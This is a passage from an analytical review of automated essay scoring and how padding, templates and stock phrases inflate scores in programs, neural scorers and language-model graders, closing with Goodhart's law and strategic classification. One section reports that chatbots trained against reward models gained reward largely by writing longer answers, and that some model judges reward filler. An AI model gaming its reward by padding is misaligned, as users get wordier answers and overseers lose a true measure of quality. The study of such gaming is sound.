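Burstein and Wolska then trained a program on features such as how often a word appeared, its share of the essay and the distance from its previous use. A given grader had also marked about 95 percent of the words the program marked, and the program found 90 percent of the words that grader marked. These figures may overstate its accuracy. Every occurrence of a word in an essay has the same values for six of the seven features, and the researchers don't say whether they kept each essay entirely in either the training or the testing data. If they didn't, the program could have learned the answer from one occurrence of "shorts" in training and applied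 it to another from the same essay in testing.

The detector mainly gave students feedback, but in version 2 of e-rater it also contributed to the style feature, which counted for 1 percent of the weight on each of the business school test's two tasks. The formula could therefore lower a student's score only slightly for repetition. The detector also looks for repeated words, not repeated ideas. Burstein and Wolska note that teachers would like students to use synonyms, and a student who does so can make the same point three times without repeating a word.

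To find off-topic essays, a program can compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question. E-rater's content features give each word a weight for this sort of comparison:

word weight = (uses of the word / uses of the essay's most frequent word) × log(number of sample essays / number of them containing the word)

Adding a second copy of an essay's text doubles both numbers in the first fraction and leaves every weight unchanged, so the comparison gives the same result and does not detect the repetition. Padding that restates the writer's own point would also pass, because it uses the right vocabulary.

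ETS also built a filter to detect the nonsense essays that Perelman's BABEL Generator produces. Perelman points out that the newer e-rater still gave many of the flagged essays high scores. In one set of 20,000, probably answers to a teacher licensing question, about 75 percent received a 5 out of 6. The filter could detect the generator's prose, but e-rater still gave higher scores for the same qualities in any essay that passed the filter. Perelman says the filter solves a problem that does not exist, because no student can bring the generator into an exam.

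### Memorized phrases and templates

Students can bring memorized text into an exam. Some of it is "shell language", stock sentences that frame an argument but contain nothing about the topic, such as "This argument rests on several assumptions that deserve closer examination." These sentences lengthen an essay, and they are usually grammatical because the student has learned them from a model essay.

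Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays and concluded that it worked well, partly because its results agreed with the judgments of two scoring experts. They then had a selection of essays rescored to see whether shell language had affected the original scores, and found no evidence that it had. This is reassuring about the GRE but is weaker evidence about e-rater, because under the GRE rule described earlier, e-rater only checks the human reader, so the original scores would have come from people.

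A template goes further than a shell by supplying nearly the whole essay, with blanks for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how test preparation companies and social media influencers promote templates for the Pearson Test of English, which people take for jobs, university places and residency. One template from the internet begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. A student who memorizes it can use it to answer many questions.

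People found it hard to tell which essays used templates. When two raters labeled 4,000 responses as templated or not, they agreed on 77.25 percent. Each rater labeled about 71 percent as templated, so they would have agreed on 59 percent by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only .446. They had particular trouble agreeing on which responses were template-free. At least one rater gave 1,608 responses that label, but both gave it to only 698 of those, or 43 percent.

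In a separate set of essays with three labels, agreement was strongest for essays with a great deal of templated text and for those with none. It was weaker when a student had started from a memorized frame and added sentences of their own. Most exam essays contain some stock phrases, so there is no natural point at which ordinary writing becomes padding. Any filter therefore needs a cutoff, and careful readers will often disagree about where to put it.

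The label also depends on what else a rater has read. Samant and colleagues say that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time and recognize it only after reading several essays with nearly the same wording. Perelman describes a similar case at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. A reader who saw only one of those essays might have thought it was well connected.

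Samant's team built a program to detect templates that a new rater would not recognize. It compares each response with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, allowing for small changes, and measures how much of the text matches neither. It then classifies the response by whether it relies heavily on templates. The researchers trained the program on 213 responses and tested it on another 106.

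| Human label | Program flagged it | Program passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of templates | 32 | 23 |
| Little or no use of templates | 0 | 51 |

The program wrongly flagged none of the 51 essays it should have passed, but with so small a sample, its true error rate on such essays could be as high as about 6 percent. It caught 58 percent of the heavily templated essays. Some of those it missed used templates that weren't on its list. The researchers had grouped lightly templated essays with the clean ones, so the program was designed to pass them.

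The list also went out of date. Each time Pearson released a new version of the detector, the share of responses it flagged jumped, then declined over the following months. The researchers found influencers and discussion forums announcing that the "algorithm had changed" and recommending different templates.

Some of the new advice was better. Videos increasingly told test-takers that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to address the question, fill the blanks with more than single words, and avoid errors in the text they added. If students followed that advice, the detector did some good beyond catching templated essays.

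### Adding a human reader

A human reader doesn't need a list of known tricks to notice padding, but padding can still raise the final score if the program's rating counts toward it. Enright and Quinlan's *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners* discusses a proposal for e-rater to provide one of the two ratings on one of TOEFL's two writing tasks, with a person providing the other. If people gave both ratings on the other task and all four ratings counted equally, e-rater would contribute a quarter of the final score.

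The next table compares this with arrangements described earlier. It shows how much of a one-point increase in the program's score from padding would remain if the difference was too small to bring in another reader.

| Arrangement | Example | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The program scores alone | WritePlacer Plus college placement | 1 point |
| The result is the average of the program and one reader | GRE, as ETS described it in 2020 | ½ point |
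| The program gives one of four equal ratings | TOEFL proposal | ¼ point |
| The program only checks the reader | GRE under the earlier rule | None |

The table leaves out any effect of padding on the human readers, who also tend to give longer essays higher scores.

State tests have used people more selectively. On the Texas tests of spring 2024, people scored responses that the engine had rated with low confidence. This sends unusual essays to human scorers, but the engine can also assign a wrong score with high confidence. A padded essay may resemble the long, high-scoring essays the engine was trained on, in which case nobody would have a reason to check it. The Pearson Test of English paired its template detector with an automated scoring model, and staff checked a sample of the flagged responses by hand when they set the detector's threshold.

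Human readers also make a more sensitive filter possible. Samant and colleagues set theirs cautiously because it worked automatically with the scoring model, so a false alarm could lower an honest student's score. If a flag only sends the essay to a person, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reader's time. A testing company could then flag many more essays and miss fewer padded ones, as long as it was willing to pay for the reading.

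### Why a filter leaves the incentive in place

Suppose a filter flags any essay in which more than a fifth of the sentences are copies. This gives a student who would have copied half the essay a reason to stop, but it does not deter one who copies a tenth of it or who rewords every copy, as some writers did in ETS's 2001 challenge. Essays that pass the filter are still scored by the same formula, so if adding words raised scores without the filter, it still does for those essays.

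The mildest padding is the hardest to filter. A rule strict enough to catch a redundant sentence would flag a large share of essays written in good faith, and the Pearson raters had trouble agreeing even on essays that mixed a template with original writing. Perelman expects students to keep padding their prose with redundant pairs of adverbs, such as "undoubtedly and indubitably", which detectors for BABEL essays are unlikely to catch.

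Changing the score itself does more to reduce the incentive to pad. E-rater counts at most three main points, so a fourth earns nothing on that feature, whether the student copied it or wrote it honestly. In 2017, PEG's owner introduced similar limits on how much each aspect of writing can contribute to the score. But such limits also withhold credit from a student whose fourth point was good.

To compare these remedies, developers need to know how much a trick raises scores before and after each change. In a 2014 article, Higgins and Heilman addressed how to measure scoring programs' susceptibility to gaming, including by repeating text and inserting topical keywords. For padding, the useful measure is how much more the added words raise the program's score than human readers' scores. The program's agreement with human readers on ordinary essays doesn't measure this, and neither does the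 number of essays a filter catches.

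## Controlled tests of neural and language-model scorers

Jones ran a small perturbation test when he added a hundred words of filler to a placement essay and resubmitted it. Such a test changes one thing in an essay and records how the score changes. Researchers now run these tests on hundreds of essays at a time, and on scorers that work very differently from PEG. Neural networks learn their own features from scored essays instead of counting features that a developer has chosen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can score an essay from written instructions alone.

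### Comparing an essay with itself

A correlation between length and score compares essays by different students. The longer essays usually also have more examples and a wider vocabulary, so the correlation can't show how changing only the length would affect the score. A perturbation test isolates the effect of a change by scoring two versions of the same student's essay that differ in just one respect.

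A human reader might also have raised the score after the change, so a careful test has people score both versions too.

Comparing an essay with itself also cancels out the scorer's strictness, which varies widely among language models. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at .47 to .56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because adding the same number to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

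Unlike PEG, a language model can give the same essay a different score the second time, because it chooses its words partly at random. In Sunkavalli's study, repeated scores of one essay by one model had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 61 points, so a 50-point gain by one essay after padding would be weak evidence that padding raised its score. With 500 essays, the standard deviation that this randomness adds to the average change falls to less than 3 points.

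The scores for the original and padded essays must also come from the same version of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. A researcher who scored the originals before that update and the padded versions after it would have mistaken the drop for a large penalty for padding.

### Fifteen tests on five scorers

*Calling Out Bluff* (Singla, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reported the most ambitious early set of perturbation tests, which altered the essays from the Hewlett Foundation competition in fifteen ways. Eight tests added text: repeated sentences, song lyrics, political speeches, lines from the reading passage, true facts, false facts, and Wikipedia sentences on and off the topic. Three deleted sentences. Three others damaged the grammar, replaced words with ill-fitting synonyms, or shuffled the sentences. The last replaced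 the essay with nonsense from the BABEL Generator.

The researchers tested five scorers. EASE used features that its developers had chosen, and the other four were neural. LSTM-MoT processed an essay as a sequence of words and averaged its outputs across the sequence. SkipFlow compared different points in the essay to estimate how coherent it was. Memory-Nets compared the essay with stored examples of each grade. The fifth combined BERT, a language model from 2018, with hand-chosen features, and its developers had trained it to detect shuffled and off-topic essays.

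According to the abstract, unrelated content raised scores on average, but the scorers differed a great deal. Adding text to an essay raised its LSTM-MoT score in only 8.6 percent of cases, but raised its Memory-Nets score in about half. The table shows the average size of the increases and decreases separately, as a percentage of the scoring range.

| Scorer | Text added: average rise | Text added: average fall | Text deleted: average rise | Text deleted: average fall |
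|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 12 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| LSTM-MoT | 6.1 | 27 | 5.9 | 26.4 |
| SkipFlow | 8.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Memory-Nets | about 30 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| BERT | 14.5 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 23.8 |

Adding text and deleting it had almost the same effect on scores. A scorer that rewarded length should have raised scores when text was added and lowered them when it was deleted. LSTM-MoT appeared to be the best of the five at penalizing padding, but it also lowered the scores of 91.5 percent of the essays that had lost sentences, so it may have penalized almost any altered essay. Memory-Nets raised the scores of about half the essays in both cases, which looks more like instability than a reward for length.

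Another comparison in the study isolates length better. The researchers inserted text in two ways, once keeping the essay's total length the same and once letting it grow. More scores rose when the essay grew, with 12 percent more for text inserted at the beginning, 7 percent more at the end and about 2 percent more in the middle, but the size of the increases hardly changed. The comparison still doesn't isolate length completely, because keeping the length the same requires removing some of the student's own text.

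Scores moved most on the short reading-comprehension answers and least on the longest essays, which averaged 710 words. Singla and colleagues concluded that long essays are harder to disturb. A simpler explanation is the difference in scoring scales. The short answers had scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, so if a program gives whole-number scores, the smallest possible change is a third or a quarter of the range. The longest essays had a scale of 0 to 60, so one point is less than 2 percent of the range.

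People also scored some of the altered essays. Nearly everyone who rated an essay with added song lyrics marked it down, by 33 percent on average. Of the eight changes they judged, repeated sentences lowered scores the least, by 16 percent, and about one person in seven gave the repetitive version a higher score, most often for clarity. Added falsehoods lowered scores by 24 percent and irrelevant truths by 29 percent, which suggests the raters cared more about whether a sentence belonged in the essay than whether it was true. Relevant and irrelevant additions had similar effects on the automated scores.

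To make the programs harder to trick, the researchers added altered essays to the training data, with scores reduced by the amount people had taken off, but the programs improved only slightly. The BERT scorer's earlier training didn't protect it from new kinds of nonsense either. On one set with a scale of 1 to 6, it gave BABEL's essays an average of 5.6, the highest of the five.

### Do language models favor longer essays?

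A language model that scores from written instructions hasn't been fitted to teachers' scores, so it doesn't necessarily share teachers' preference for longer essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared language models' scores with teachers' scores on nearly 40,000 essays. The best scorer was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that is now well behind the leading models.

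The essays came from three collections. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score. DREsS and ELLIPSE contain essays by people learning English, with separate scores for traits such as content and grammar. The last two columns of the table convert the correlations into points per 100 extra words. These figures are rough estimates based on the published standard deviations, and for DREsS and ELLIPSE they describe an average trait.

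| Essays | Number | Length and human scores | Length and Llama's scores | Human points per 100 words | Llama's points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | .71 | .47 | .48 | .23 to .29 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | .37 | .39 | .20 | .17 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | .18 | .33 | .06 | .08 to .09 |

On ASAP 2.0, human scores rose about twice as fast with length as Llama's did. On ELLIPSE, Llama's scores had nearly double the correlation with length that human scores had, but the rates at which the two rose with length differed by only about .03 of a point per 100 words on a 1-to-5 scale. The correlation could be higher despite this small difference because Llama's scores varied less.

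Kucia and colleagues infer from ASAP 2.0 that Llama followed the rubric more strictly than human raters and did not confuse length with quality as they do. They may be right, but inaccurate scoring also lowers the correlation with length, and random scores would not correlate with length at all. Llama's agreement with the human scores on these essays was moderate, with a weighted kappa of at most .60, so error could explain some of the low correlation.

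Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found something closer to a reversed length bias. They had three GPT models and three Llama models score 5,269 essays from the Hewlett competition and DREsS. The models tended to score short, underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with minor errors lower. Some short essays got credit for addressing the question even though the argument was thin, and some excellent essays lost points for spelling and punctuation errors that the human readers had overlooked.

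Mathew and colleagues grouped essays by the human score, which can bias this comparison. The essays that a reader scored lowest will include some that the reader judged too harshly, and almost any other scorer would rate those higher. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping essays by one reader's scores and comparing the models with a second reader. On two of four sets from the Hewlett competition, all eleven models he tested still gave weak essays relatively high scores and strong essays relatively low ones. These are the two sets that Mathew and colleagues used, so their finding is probably real there. Of the remaining two sets, one didn't show the pattern, and the other, which consisted of long narratives, showed the reverse.

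These results don't support the idea that language models exaggerate the human preference for long essays. But the essays were all ordinary, so the results don't show how the models would score an essay that a student had padded.

### When copying stops paying

Repeating an essay's full text would have raised its score under the first PEG formula, and the same trick still worked on a scorer that Ravindran and Choi tested in 2025. Their scorer was built on a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. Duplicating the whole response raised the average score by .93 on a scale of 1 to 6.

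Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, repeated the experiment on a newer system and got the opposite result. Their scorer uses GPT-5 models to check an answer for particular behaviors, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression formula then turns these findings into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers by 318 students and had the system score them again. Cohen's d in the table is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

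| Added text | Average words | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 | −.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −.01 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | .01 |
| A stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 | .16 |

Doubling an answer lowered its score by about .3 of a point. Restating the situation added 42 words but did not raise the score. Only the twelve-word stock sentence raised scores: "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." In it, the writer claims several of the virtues that such a test is meant to assess. The standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more from the sentence than strong ones.

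Students have little reason to repeat an answer within a response to a scorer like this, because a second copy adds no new behavior. The system also penalized answers to the wrong question. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score dropped from 3.11 to 1.69. When the new question tested the same skill, the average dropped only to 2.38. A student who memorized one answer for any question about collaboration would therefore lose points, but would still do better than a student who wrote about a different skill.

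These results may not carry over to essays. The answers averaged 54 words and came from a test of judgment that isn't supposed to reward good writing. The system looked for specific behaviors, whereas a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot usually just asks for a grade. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. They did not have people score the altered answers, so it is unknown whether human readers would have penalized copying more heavily.

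### What the prompt and rubric change

A developer can change how a language model scores essays by rewriting its instructions. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, measured this effect on 541 essays by third and fourth graders. They first gave each model the task, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step. They then assigned it the role of an experienced rater who knew how children of that age write. Finally, they added five scored essays. The table shows each model's agreement with a human rater, as weighted kappa, under the simplest and fullest prompts.

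| Scorer | Simplest prompt | Fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .43 | .60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .30 | .69 |

PEG reached .76 on the same essays, and two human raters reached .91 on the 57 that both had scored. Huang works for PEG's owner, and PEG had the advantage of training on many earlier essays from the same grades. PEG now combines more than 800 features with neural networks, so it is no longer a simple formula either.

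Kucia and colleagues found that giving Llama the full rubric, instead of just asking for a score, raised its agreement on ASAP 2.0 from .53 to .60 but lowered it from .32 to .24 on ELLIPSE, which required six separate trait scores. They suggest that long descriptions of several traits at once may interfere with each other.

Better agreement with human scores could make a model favor long essays more. On ASAP 2.0, human scores correlated with length at .71 and Llama's at only .47, so a prompt that brought Llama's scores closer to the human ones would probably also raise their correlation with length. Including scored examples in the prompt might do this directly if the best examples are also the longest, as they usually would be. Kucia and colleagues did not report length correlations separately for each prompt, so we can't tell from their study whether this happened.

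Telling a model to ignore length may not work. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a similar instruction about writing style. He added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to 180 student responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing, while keeping the content the same. Both models he tested gave the altered essays significantly different scores, with effects from .64 to 4.25 standard deviations, although the prompt had told them not to let style influence the grade. Grammar is a fair criterion for many essays, but here the models counted it against instructions. An instruction to ignore length needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on it.

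### Models that judge other models

Language models also judge one another's answers because human judges are slow and expensive, which is much the same reason Page wanted a computer to grade essays. The judge typically gets a question and two answers and picks the better one. These judgments give researchers a large body of evidence about how length affects scorers that do process meaning.

Developers use a related kind of scorer, called a reward model, to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. In the usual version, it gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

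probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A reward model that learns this pattern will score the longer answer about .41 higher, the difference that corresponds to a probability of .60. When developers then train a chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model, the easiest way for it to gain that .41 is to write more. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers were a large part of what such training produced. In their experiments, rewarding a model only for length reproduced most of the improvement that the full reward model had produced.

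To separate length from quality, *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, used pairs of answers that people had rated as ties. Every model it tested picked the longer answer significantly more often. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so the shorter answer may have been better in some of these ties, which would mean the models' bias was larger than it looked. The bias had little effect on how the chatbots ranked, partly because ties made up only about a fifth of the pairs.

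*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a perturbation test, which does not rely on ties. It added filler to answers and checked whether five judges preferred the longer versions. On a measure where zero means no preference, three judges, including Llama, favored the padded answers by .24 to .44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −.04, and Claude leaned toward the shorter answers at −.12.

The researchers also cut off complete answers partway through, so that the longer version was better. All five judges chose it between 88 and 100 percent of the time. This test matters because a judge that simply disliked long answers would have done well on the first one. Claude and GPT-4o passed both, so they were responding to what the extra words contained. The other three could tell a complete answer from a truncated one but still gave credit for filler, so a judge can evidently understand a text and still favor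 length.

### Length-controlled comparison

If a judge is known to favor long answers, a statistical adjustment can remove much of the effect afterward. The best-known example is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the judge's choices:

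log odds of winning = difference between the models + effect of length difference + effect of the question's difficulty

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. After fitting the equation, the researcher sets the length term to zero and calculates how often the chatbot would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. Suppose a chatbot wins 60 percent of its comparisons, which is a log odds of .41, and its longer answers account for .30 of that. Without the length term, the log odds are .11 and the chatbot wins about 53 percent. Dubois and colleagues let the effect of length level off when the difference in length was very large, much as Page's fourth root had done for essays.

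The adjustment made it harder for a chatbot to climb the rankings by being wordy, and it brought the rankings closer to those based on people's votes. But it can't separate filler from useful detail. If one chatbot writes longer answers because it completes the task while its rival stops halfway, the adjustment will treat part of its deserved advantage as an effect of length. A similar adjustment to essay scores would carry the same risk.

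Studies from 2026 differ on how much length bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the length preference of 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions, using a measure based on Dubois and colleagues' work. The largest value was .010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below .005. The researchers concluded that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially over the previous two generations of models, but cautioned that they had used only one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length differences.

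In October, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reported a bias toward wordiness in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. The same judges showed almost none of another well-known bias, favoring an answer because it came first or second. The two studies used different tests and largely different judges, so both could be right. A judge's verdicts might depend little on length differences between ordinary answers and still change when someone rewrites an answer to be wordier. Rewriting an answer this way is closer to what a student does when padding an essay.

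## Why a measure that predicts well can fail once people aim at it

Length can predict the quality of timed essays without causing it, because both depend on the writer's skill. Skilled writers have more to say and find the words faster, so in 25 minutes they usually produce better and longer essays. Padding an essay makes it longer without improving the writer's skill or the essay's quality.

Longer essays tend to be better, but that is no reason to expect that lengthening an essay will improve it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, illustrate this difference with a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skill may lead engineers to contribute more, in which case an applicant who contributes more to impress the company doesn't become a better engineer. Or contributing may teach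 people to program, in which case the applicant does improve. Either would produce a correlation between contributions and skill, so the company can't tell from the correlation which is true.

Miller and colleagues use this to separate gaming from improvement. Gaming raises the score but not the quality it should measure, while improvement raises both. A student who adds a second example has probably improved the essay, and one who restates the first example has only padded it, but the word count may rise by the same amount. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that, because the same feature can change in either way, labeling it causal or non-causal can be meaningless. A fuller diagram would add a box for content, with arrows to both quality and length, and a box for padding, with an arrow only to length.

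### A model with numbers

How much padding weakens word count as a measure of quality depends largely on who pads. Suppose a program scores essays only by length. An essay's "quality" and "natural length" are the quality and length it would have had without padding. Quality and length are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and when nobody pads they correlate at .6, about as strongly as length and score did on the SAT essay.

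observed length = natural length + padding

If every student pads their essay by the same amount, the longest essays are still the longest, and the correlation remains .6. But scores rise while the essays get worse. If everyone adds one standard deviation of length, the share of students above a cutoff at the old average goes from 50 percent to 84 percent. The testing company can raise the cutoff, but then students would have to pad to keep the same chance of passing. An average student who didn't pad would fall from the 50th percentile to the 16th.

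If some students pad more than others, and the amount has nothing to do with their quality or natural length, padding adds noise. With s as the standard deviation of padding, the correlation becomes:

correlation = .6 / √(1 + s²)

If weaker writers pad their essays more than stronger writers do, length loses its predictive value faster. When students add 0.6 standard deviations of length for each standard deviation drop in writing quality, the padding exactly cancels the original relationship between length and quality. The last column of the table assumes that quality and length follow bell curves.

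| Who pads | Correlation of length and quality | Share of the longer half of essays that are also in the better half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or everyone equally | .60 | 70% |
| Padding unrelated to quality, standard deviation 1 | .42 | 64% |
| Padding unrelated to quality, standard deviation 2 | .27 | 59% |
| Weaker writers pad more | 0 | 50% |
| Stronger writers pad more, by the same .6 | .83 | 81% |

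The last row shows that students can still be gaming the scorer when the correlation is high. If the best students also have the best coaching, they may pad their essays the most, and length will then predict quality better than it did when no one padded.

The correlations in the middle rows are slightly too high because they don't account for the harm that padding does to the essay. If each standard deviation of padding makes an essay .2 of a standard deviation worse, the correlations of .42 and .27 drop to .28 and −.08. In the second case, longer essays are on average slightly worse than shorter ones, since so many of them are long only because of filler.

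### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists know this problem from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, called the results troublesome and at times unhappy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, first appeared in 1975). He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Banks, for example, could easily invent new kinds of financial assets when the authorities tried to control the old ones.

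*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The correlation between length and quality in good-faith essays is real in this sense, and it depends on students having little reason to pad. People often shorten the law to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, but Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. His wording allows for cases where the correlation survives, such as when all students pad equally.

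*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a similar law that the psychologist Donald Campbell stated in the 1970s. The more people use a social statistic to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of his examples was a program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their students' test scores rose. The contractors taught students the answers to questions on the final test.

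Campbell's law covers damage that Goodhart's law does not. If all students pad their essays equally, length still ranks them as well as it did before, so the statistical relationship has not broken down. But the students have learned to write worse essays, and their teachers may have spent class time helping them do it.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures of this kind into several types, which need different remedies. Regressional Goodhart occurs even if nobody games the measure, because choosing the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the model, essays that are two standard deviations longer than average are only 1.2 standard deviations better. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the measure reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. A formula fitted to essays of 100 to 500 words provides little evidence about an essay of 1,000 words. Developers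 can limit this problem by capping length or by using something like its fourth root, as Page later did.

Padding is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis, a person who wants the reward raises the measure by changing something that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied it. A larger sample of ordinary essays would therefore not have solved PEG's problem. If nobody in the sample padded, the regression could not estimate the effect of padding, however many essays Page added to his 272.

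### Two threats to validity

Testing specialists describe the same failures as problems of construct validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article by the ETS researcher Messick, lists construct underrepresentation as one of two main threats to construct validity. It occurs when a test leaves out an important part of the ability it is meant to measure. The first PEG formula had this problem because it did not measure meaning.

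The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also reflect something outside the ability. In one form, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness, something about the test lets certain people score too high for reasons unrelated to the ability. Padding is an example. Another form, construct-irrelevant difficulty, makes scores too low. A test that rewards length could do this to a good writer who is concise or who writes slowly by hand.

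Fixing a scorer's reliance on length does not necessarily fix its failure to process meaning, or the reverse. If Page had dropped length from the formula, PEG would still have ignored meaning. Some language models that judge other models' answers do process meaning but still reward filler. The two problems can also make each other worse. Because PEG did not measure whether a sentence added anything to an essay, an empty sentence counted as much toward length as a good one.

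Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as reliable, meaning consistent rather than random. Testing companies often deal with error by collecting more scores, but this does not remove consistent error. Averaging the scores of several essays gives a better estimate of a student's ability if the essays vary in length by chance, but if the student pads every essay by the same amount, the average stays too high however many essays the student writes.

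It is not always clear what counts as irrelevant. Messick notes that the ability to communicate mathematical ideas could be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but essential to a test of a broader mathematical ability. The ability to write quickly is similarly hard to classify, and Perelman and the College Board disagreed partly about that. Padding is easier to classify, since nobody thinks a willingness to add filler is part of writing well.

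### When students find it cheaper to fake than to improve

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification: people respond to a scoring rule by changing the features it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children tend to do better at school if their parents own more books. If schools used this to choose students, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, people change a feature whenever the gain exceeds the cost, and the designer chooses a rule that anticipates these changes.

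One response is to set a higher cutoff. Suppose a college wants to pass students who would naturally write at least 300 words, and students will add up to 100 words of filler to pass. With a cutoff of 300, everyone who would naturally write at least 200 words passes. With a cutoff of 400, only the intended students pass, but those who would naturally write 300 to 399 words have to pad their essays. The higher cutoff also fails if some students find padding easier than others. Miller and colleagues warn more generally that rules designed only to resist gaming can be too strict and can burden the people they judge.

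Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can lead people to improve. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. In a simple version, an hour of study raises both the test score and the homework score by 2 points, an hour of cheating raises the test score by 3, and an hour of copying raises the homework score by 3. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating gains the most points. If both scores count equally, studying is better because it gains 4 points, while cheating or copying gains 3.

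If the tricks are easy enough, no choice of weights will work. Suppose cheating and copying each gain 5 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on both scores, which is better than the 2 points from an hour of study. When each trick raises only one feature, the teacher can make studying the best choice only if the following sum, taken over all the features, is at least 1:

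sum of (gain from an hour of study / gain from an hour of the trick) ≥ 1

The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 in the first case and 2/5 + 2/5 = .8 in the second.

This result lends some support to Page's argument that it would be hard to coach a writer on thirty or more features at once. If practice improves thirty features, and the trick for each one works ten times as fast as practice, the sum is 30 × 1/10 = 3, so some set of weights would make practice the best use of a student's time. One set that works in the simple version makes each feature's weight inversely proportional to how quickly its trick raises it, so the easiest features to fake count least. But Page chose weights to match teachers' scores, and the largest went to length, one of the easiest features to fake. A trick that raises many features at once, such as copying a paragraph when the program uses raw counts, would weaken his argument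 further.

The comparison also assumes that students have time to improve. Practice may be the better choice over a school year. A student with five minutes left in an exam doesn't have time to become a better writer but can still add a paragraph.

To choose weights that encourage improvement, a developer has to know which changes to an essay make it better. Correlations between features and scores are not enough to show this. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a difficult problem of causal inference. A perturbation test in which people also score the padded essays would provide some of the missing causal information.

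Developers can also give less weight to features that people can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows that this can make decisions more accurate than using the weights that best fit people's current behavior. The numerical model illustrates why. For a score based only on length, the best-fitting weight is .6/(1 + s²). Suppose the standard deviation of padding is proportional to the weight on length, and equals 1 when the weight is .3. A weight of .3 then fits the essays that students write in response to it, because .6/(1 + 1²) = .3. Reducing the weight to .25 lowers the standard deviation of padding to .83, which raises the correlation between length and quality from .42 to .46. The average squared error of the predictions falls only from .82 to .81, so reducing the weight helps a little but does not solve the problem.

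### The case for proxies

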